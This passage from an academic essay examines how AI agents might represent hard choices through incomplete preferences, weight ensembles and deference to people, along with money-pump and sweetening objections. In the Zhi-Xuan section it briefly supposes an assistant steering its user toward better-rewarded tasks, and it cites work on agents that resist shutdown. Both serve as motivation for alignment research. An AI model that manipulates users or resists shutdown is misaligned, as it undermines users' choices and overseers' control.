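The same approach works for uncertain outcomes. In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, Kurata and Nakamura (2026) use a model that Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proposed in 2004. Each person has a set of utility functions and ranks one prospect at least as high as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under all of them. The usual principle for groups requires a planner who acts for the group to respect any preference that everybody shares, but not a shared decision to withhold judgement. Kurata and Nakamura add a principle that requires this too. The two principles imply that if everyone has the same set of utility functions,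 the planner must also have that set. For example, if several drivers all accept the range from 0.6 to 0.8, their planner couldn't adopt 0.7 alone.

Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, start from the set of all permissible preference orderings and define how close one option is to being better than, worse than or as good as another. If every w in the driver's range counts equally, the original route 2 is better on about 64 per cent of the range and the improved one on 75 per cent. So the improvement makes a difference even though the choice remains hard. Letting the driver follow the majority would bring back the single set of weights, because in this example the majority always agrees with the middle weight, 0.7. With three or more values, majorities among the weightings can also form a cycle, ranking A above B, B above C and C above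 A, as majorities among people can.

The ends of the range may look as arbitrary as a single weight, since it is hard to say why 0.8 should be permissible and 0.81 not. But a small mistake about an end does less damage. It can make a clear choice hard or a hard choice clear, while a small mistake about a single weight can make the agent prefer the wrong option.

A designer can use several weightings without deciding why some choices are hard. In *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, Chang divides the standard view of ranking into two claims. The first is that a scale of units can always measure how much better one thing is than another, at least where the size of the difference means anything. The second is that "better", "worse" and "equally good" cover every case. A designer who uses several weightings gives up the common unit but leaves the second claim open.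 Broome could treat each weighting as one way to make "better" precise, and Rabinowicz could treat it as one preference that a reasonable person may have.

### Whether an optimiser can recognise a hard choice

Most software agents have a single objective function and therefore never identify a choice as hard. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, calls this the identification problem. A self-driving car's planner, for example, usually adds up weighted scores for safety, comfort, progress, energy use and keeping to the centre of the lane, then chooses the path with the best total. Engineers adjust the weights in test scenarios, and nobody claims the result is a defensible moral judgement about risk.

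An agent can instead calculate which options are Pareto-optimal and leave the choice among them open. Wang describes research in which Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers. One policy ranked patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for their distance from the donor hospital. The researchers discarded the policies that weren't Pareto-optimal and left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

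Wang argues that checking for Pareto-optimality doesn't identify hard choices either. Preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake can both be Pareto-optimal, because only the second provides cake, but choosing between them isn't hard. The method also doesn't distinguish hard choices from ties. A basket of three apples and four oranges and a basket of one apple and seven oranges are both Pareto-optimal, whether a shopper values them equally or can't rank them.

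This criticism is correct. If an agent scores options by weighted sums, considering only Pareto-optimality is the same as allowing every possible set of weights, including one that puts cake above millions of lives. The choice between cake and lives becomes easy again if the agent rules out weights like these.

Wang also rejects measuring how evenly an agent spreads its probabilities over the options. An agent may give each of two options a 50 per cent chance because they are equally good, because it lacks information or because the choice is hard.

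Large language models are harder to assess, since they can describe a choice as hard and explain why. Wang replies that a model advising someone on a holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona is predicting text in the role of a decision-maker, without weighing the two cities. Wang also thinks training it on people's judgements would be impractical, because most people can't distinguish a hard choice from uncertainty or indifference. This seems too pessimistic, since people don't need the concept of a hard choice to say whether a slightly cheaper hotel in Lisbon would make them choose Lisbon. As in the small-improvement argument, their answers can distinguish a hard choice from a tie, though not from ignorance, and researchers could use them to check a model's predictions.

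According to Wang, the identification problem matters partly because ethical experts might agree that no exact weights are correct. An agent that needs exact weights could not represent that view, even if every expert held it. An agent also cannot tell from a booking for Lisbon whether the traveller always preferred Lisbon, came to prefer it after long thought or picked it arbitrarily.

Wang adds that people would distrust an agent that never found any choice hard, just as they would distrust Sartre's student if he had left his mother without hesitation. This is the weakest of the reasons, because Wang accepts that people have long relied on conventional software with the same limitation, and a navigation program doesn't seem callous for choosing a route at once.

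### Testing the ensemble

Wang suggests using an ensemble, a group of reward models with slightly different weights. If all the models score the same option highest, the agent prefers it. If they all score two options equally, the agent is indifferent. If they score different options highest, the choice is hard. Wang presents this as a concept and doesn't test it.

On the two routes, the ensemble works if its models include the ends of the range. Models with w at 0.6 and 0.8 rank different routes first, and still do after the small improvement. But models at 0.6, 0.65 and 0.7 all rank route 2 first, so the agent would wrongly treat the choice as clear. Adding more models in the middle would not help. The ensemble has to cover the whole permissible range, and somebody has to decide what that range is.

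The ensemble is much worse at recognising ties. If there are two values, two models with different weights can both rate a pair of options equally only if the options have the same score on each value. The agent would therefore classify the two bundles of fruit as a hard choice even for a shopper who is indifferent between them, which is the mistake Wang finds in Pareto methods. One remedy is to fix some exchange rates and vary others. If every model has the same rate between time and fuel but a different weight for safety, the agent can recognise a tie between two equally safe routes, one slightly faster and the other using slightly less fuel.

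With three or more options, another problem is that the permissible options can depend on how the robot compares them. The care plans from earlier scored (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on health and company. If the weight of health may be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, every pair of plans is a hard choice, so a robot that compares the plans two at a time regards all three as permissible. But no model in the ensemble ranks the balanced plan first, so a robot that considers only each model's top-ranked plan will always exclude it. A designer who wants to keep balanced options available should use pairwise comparisons.

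The agent also cannot tell from the models' answers alone why they differ. Wang distinguishes the ensemble from robust optimisation, a method for choosing well when the correct weights exist but are unknown. In the ensemble, all the weights are supposed to be permissible even when nothing is unknown. The calculation can be identical in both cases, so the designer has to record separately which differences between the models reflect missing information, such as a car's fuel consumption, and which reflect permissible priorities.

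### Picking, resolving and deferring

An agent that recognizes a choice as hard must still act. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, objects that methods with several objectives only postpone weighing values. When the agent acts, it must use a hidden weighting, break the tie arbitrarily or ask a person, and asking a person every time is impractical.

An arbitrary choice doesn't necessarily reflect a hidden weighting, though. If the driver tosses a coin and takes route 1, the driver might not pay anything to avoid route 2, and might take it if a passenger asked. An agent that secretly ranked route 1 higher would have a reason to pay and to refuse the request. This matters for an agent that can influence other people, because an agent with no preference between two permissible outcomes has no motive to push people towards either.

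Wang thinks tossing a coin is fine when little is at stake, as in choosing between a weekend in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, but often seems wrong in a case like the student's. Chang, by Wang's account, holds that there is always something wrong with picking arbitrarily between options that are on a par. Chang thinks a person can instead commit to one of them. A student who commits to the Free French makes himself someone for whom that cause has more weight, and so gains a reason to go that he didn't have before.

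Wang likewise defines resolving a hard choice as forming a preference through deliberation, and argues that current AI agents can't do this. Wang calls this inability the resolution problem. Some programs revise their own reward functions, but they do so under learning rules and for purposes that people gave them. Wang is undecided about whether anyone should solve the problem. An agent that could change its priorities might be easier to hold accountable for its choices, if machines can be accountable at all, but it would also be harder to predict and might pursue goals that nobody wanted. The argument that agents can't resolve hard choices relies on expert opinion and the lack of a known method, so it's weaker than the argument about single objective functions.

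In a passage that Wang quotes, Chang advises that a machine faced with a hard choice should "halt its processing and await human input". This lets the person who will live with the decision make the commitment. Deferring works for the choice of a medical treatment, which can usually wait an hour, but not for a car that faces several hard choices in a minute, where handing over control could cause an accident. In such cases the designer has to decide in advance which permissible option the car should take.

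The way an agent learns about people can also discourage it from deferring to them. In a model by Benavoli and colleagues, a robot can act, do nothing or let a person decide. The robot learns the person's utilities from earlier choices in which the person could not answer that neither option was better. Benavoli and colleagues assume that someone forced to choose in this way weighs the competing considerations slightly differently each time. The person will therefore sometimes reverse an earlier choice, and the robot will interpret the reversal as a mistake.

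Suppose that the driver's w varies evenly between 0.6 and 0.8. If the driver has to choose, they take route 2 about 64 per cent of the time. A robot that is certain the true weight is 0.7 calculates totals of −1.83 for route 2 and −1.86 for route 1. It treats the driver's choices of route 1, more than a third of the total, as small mistakes, so it takes route 2 without asking. If people can report that they have no preference, the robot can represent both sets of priorities. Benavoli and colleagues prove that, for a rational person, deferring is then never dominated, meaning that no other action beats it on the person's competing utilities taken together. The robot therefore has no decisive reason not to defer, although it still might not. A robot that remains uncertain about the person's utilities may also defer, even if it learned from forced choices.

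In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) see gaps in an agent's preferences as useful in themselves. In their account, people evaluate options by separate standards, weigh those standards against each other where the context allows, and then act on preferences that may still have gaps. A person may readily trade speed against cost when choosing a delivery service but have no rate for trading political freedom against material security when deciding whether to emigrate.

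Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general assistant should have complete preferences within each task but none between tasks. Suppose an assistant adds up its rewards across all its tasks, and gets 10 an hour for proofreading but 4 for tax returns. It then has an incentive to persuade its user to ask for proofreading. Setting both rewards to 10 would remove the incentive only until one task became slightly easier. If the assistant instead has preferences that leave the two tasks incomparable, a small advantage in one gives it no reason to steer the user toward that task. The proposal builds on Elliott Thornley's work on agents that don't resist shutdown, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to engineer such preferences at scale.

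More broadly, they want AI systems to follow standards that suit their roles, such as the standards of a good assistant, and that the people affected have agreed on. Wang objects that these standards can conflict too. A good assistant should be both honest and considerate, but agreeing on both doesn't determine how blunt it should be about a user's first novel. The proposal changes who sets the standards, but it still needs a rule for deciding when they conflict.

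### Money pumps

The best-known objection to incomplete preferences is that other people can exploit anyone who has them. Suppose the driver has a pass for the improved version of route 2. Someone offers to exchange it for a pass for route 1, and then to exchange that for a pass for the original route 2. In each trade neither route is better, so the driver may accept both. The driver then has a pass for a route that is worse than the improved version for every permissible w, and would pay a small fee to get the improved version back, after which the trader can start again. Decision theorists call such a series of trades a money pump, and the philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses one to argue that rational preferences must be complete.

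The pump works only if the driver agrees to both exchanges, which the driver's preferences don't require. Thornley replies, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree, that an agent can protect itself by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. So after giving up the improved route 2, the driver refuses the original version. Sami Petersen has developed this into a formal rule and shown that it protects agents with incomplete preferences. The rule would also stop Broome's student from rejecting the safe route to England one day and taking the dangerous one the next.

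The drawback is that an agent's past now affects what it may choose. If two drivers with passes for route 1 and identical priorities receive the same offer, one may accept it, while the other must refuse because they once had something better. Gustafsson's argument rules this out by relying on the principle that only the possibilities still open to an agent matter. The principle is attractive because people shouldn't let past losses distort their decisions. But the driver who refuses is keeping to a plan that avoids a result they could have foreseen to be worse, which seems reasonable and is different from trying to recover a loss.

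Another defence is to choose one permissible w, such as 0.78, and use it throughout the series of trades. The driver would then keep route 1 and avoid the pump. During that series, the driver would behave just like an agent with a single correct weight, but may use another permissible weight on the next trip or let a passenger choose it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that decision theorists commonly think rationality requires only that it be possible to fill the gaps in an agent's preferences consistently. A set of weights always meets this condition, because each weighting in it fills all the gaps.

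### Hare's sweetened options

The philosopher Caspar Hare's 2010 article "Take the Sugar" describes a puzzle about hard choices under uncertainty. In a version adapted to the two routes, a coin toss determines which of two sealed envelopes contains the pass for route 1 and which the pass for route 2. The left envelope also contains a voucher that raises the sustainability of the route on its pass by 0.1. The driver doesn't know how the coin landed.

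| Coin | Left envelope | Right envelope | Left is better if w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Route 1 with the voucher | Route 2 | above 0.70 |
| Tails | Route 2 with the voucher | Route 1 | below 0.75 |

It seems obvious that the driver should take the left envelope. Both envelopes offer an even chance of each route, and only the left one adds a voucher. For every w from 0.6 to 0.8, the left envelope's expected total is higher by 0.02 to 0.04.

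But if the driver could look inside the envelopes, the preference would disappear. The choice would be hard after heads, because 0.70 is within the permissible range, and also after tails, because 0.75 is too. The driver knows in advance that full information would leave no preference for either envelope, so it's puzzling that the driver should have one without that information.

A defender of the left envelope can reply that having no preference is different from judging two things equally good. If the driver knew that the envelopes would be equally good either way, it would make sense to treat them as equally good now. But a driver who merely lacks a preference hasn't made that judgement, and the lack of a preference can't override the advantage of the voucher. Repeating the choice supports this reply. Over a thousand tosses, a driver who always takes the left envelope gets about 500 trips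 on each route, all with vouchers, while one who always takes the right envelope gets much the same trips without them.

Someone who chooses only once can still object that they will get one particular route, not a mixture of trips, and that this route isn't better than the other. The set of weights doesn't settle this, because the designer can apply it either to expected totals or to the contents of the envelopes after each possible toss. The first method requires the driver to take the voucher, and the second lets the driver leave it behind. For a robot that makes thousands of similar decisions, the first is clearly better, because under the second it could leave a voucher behind every time.
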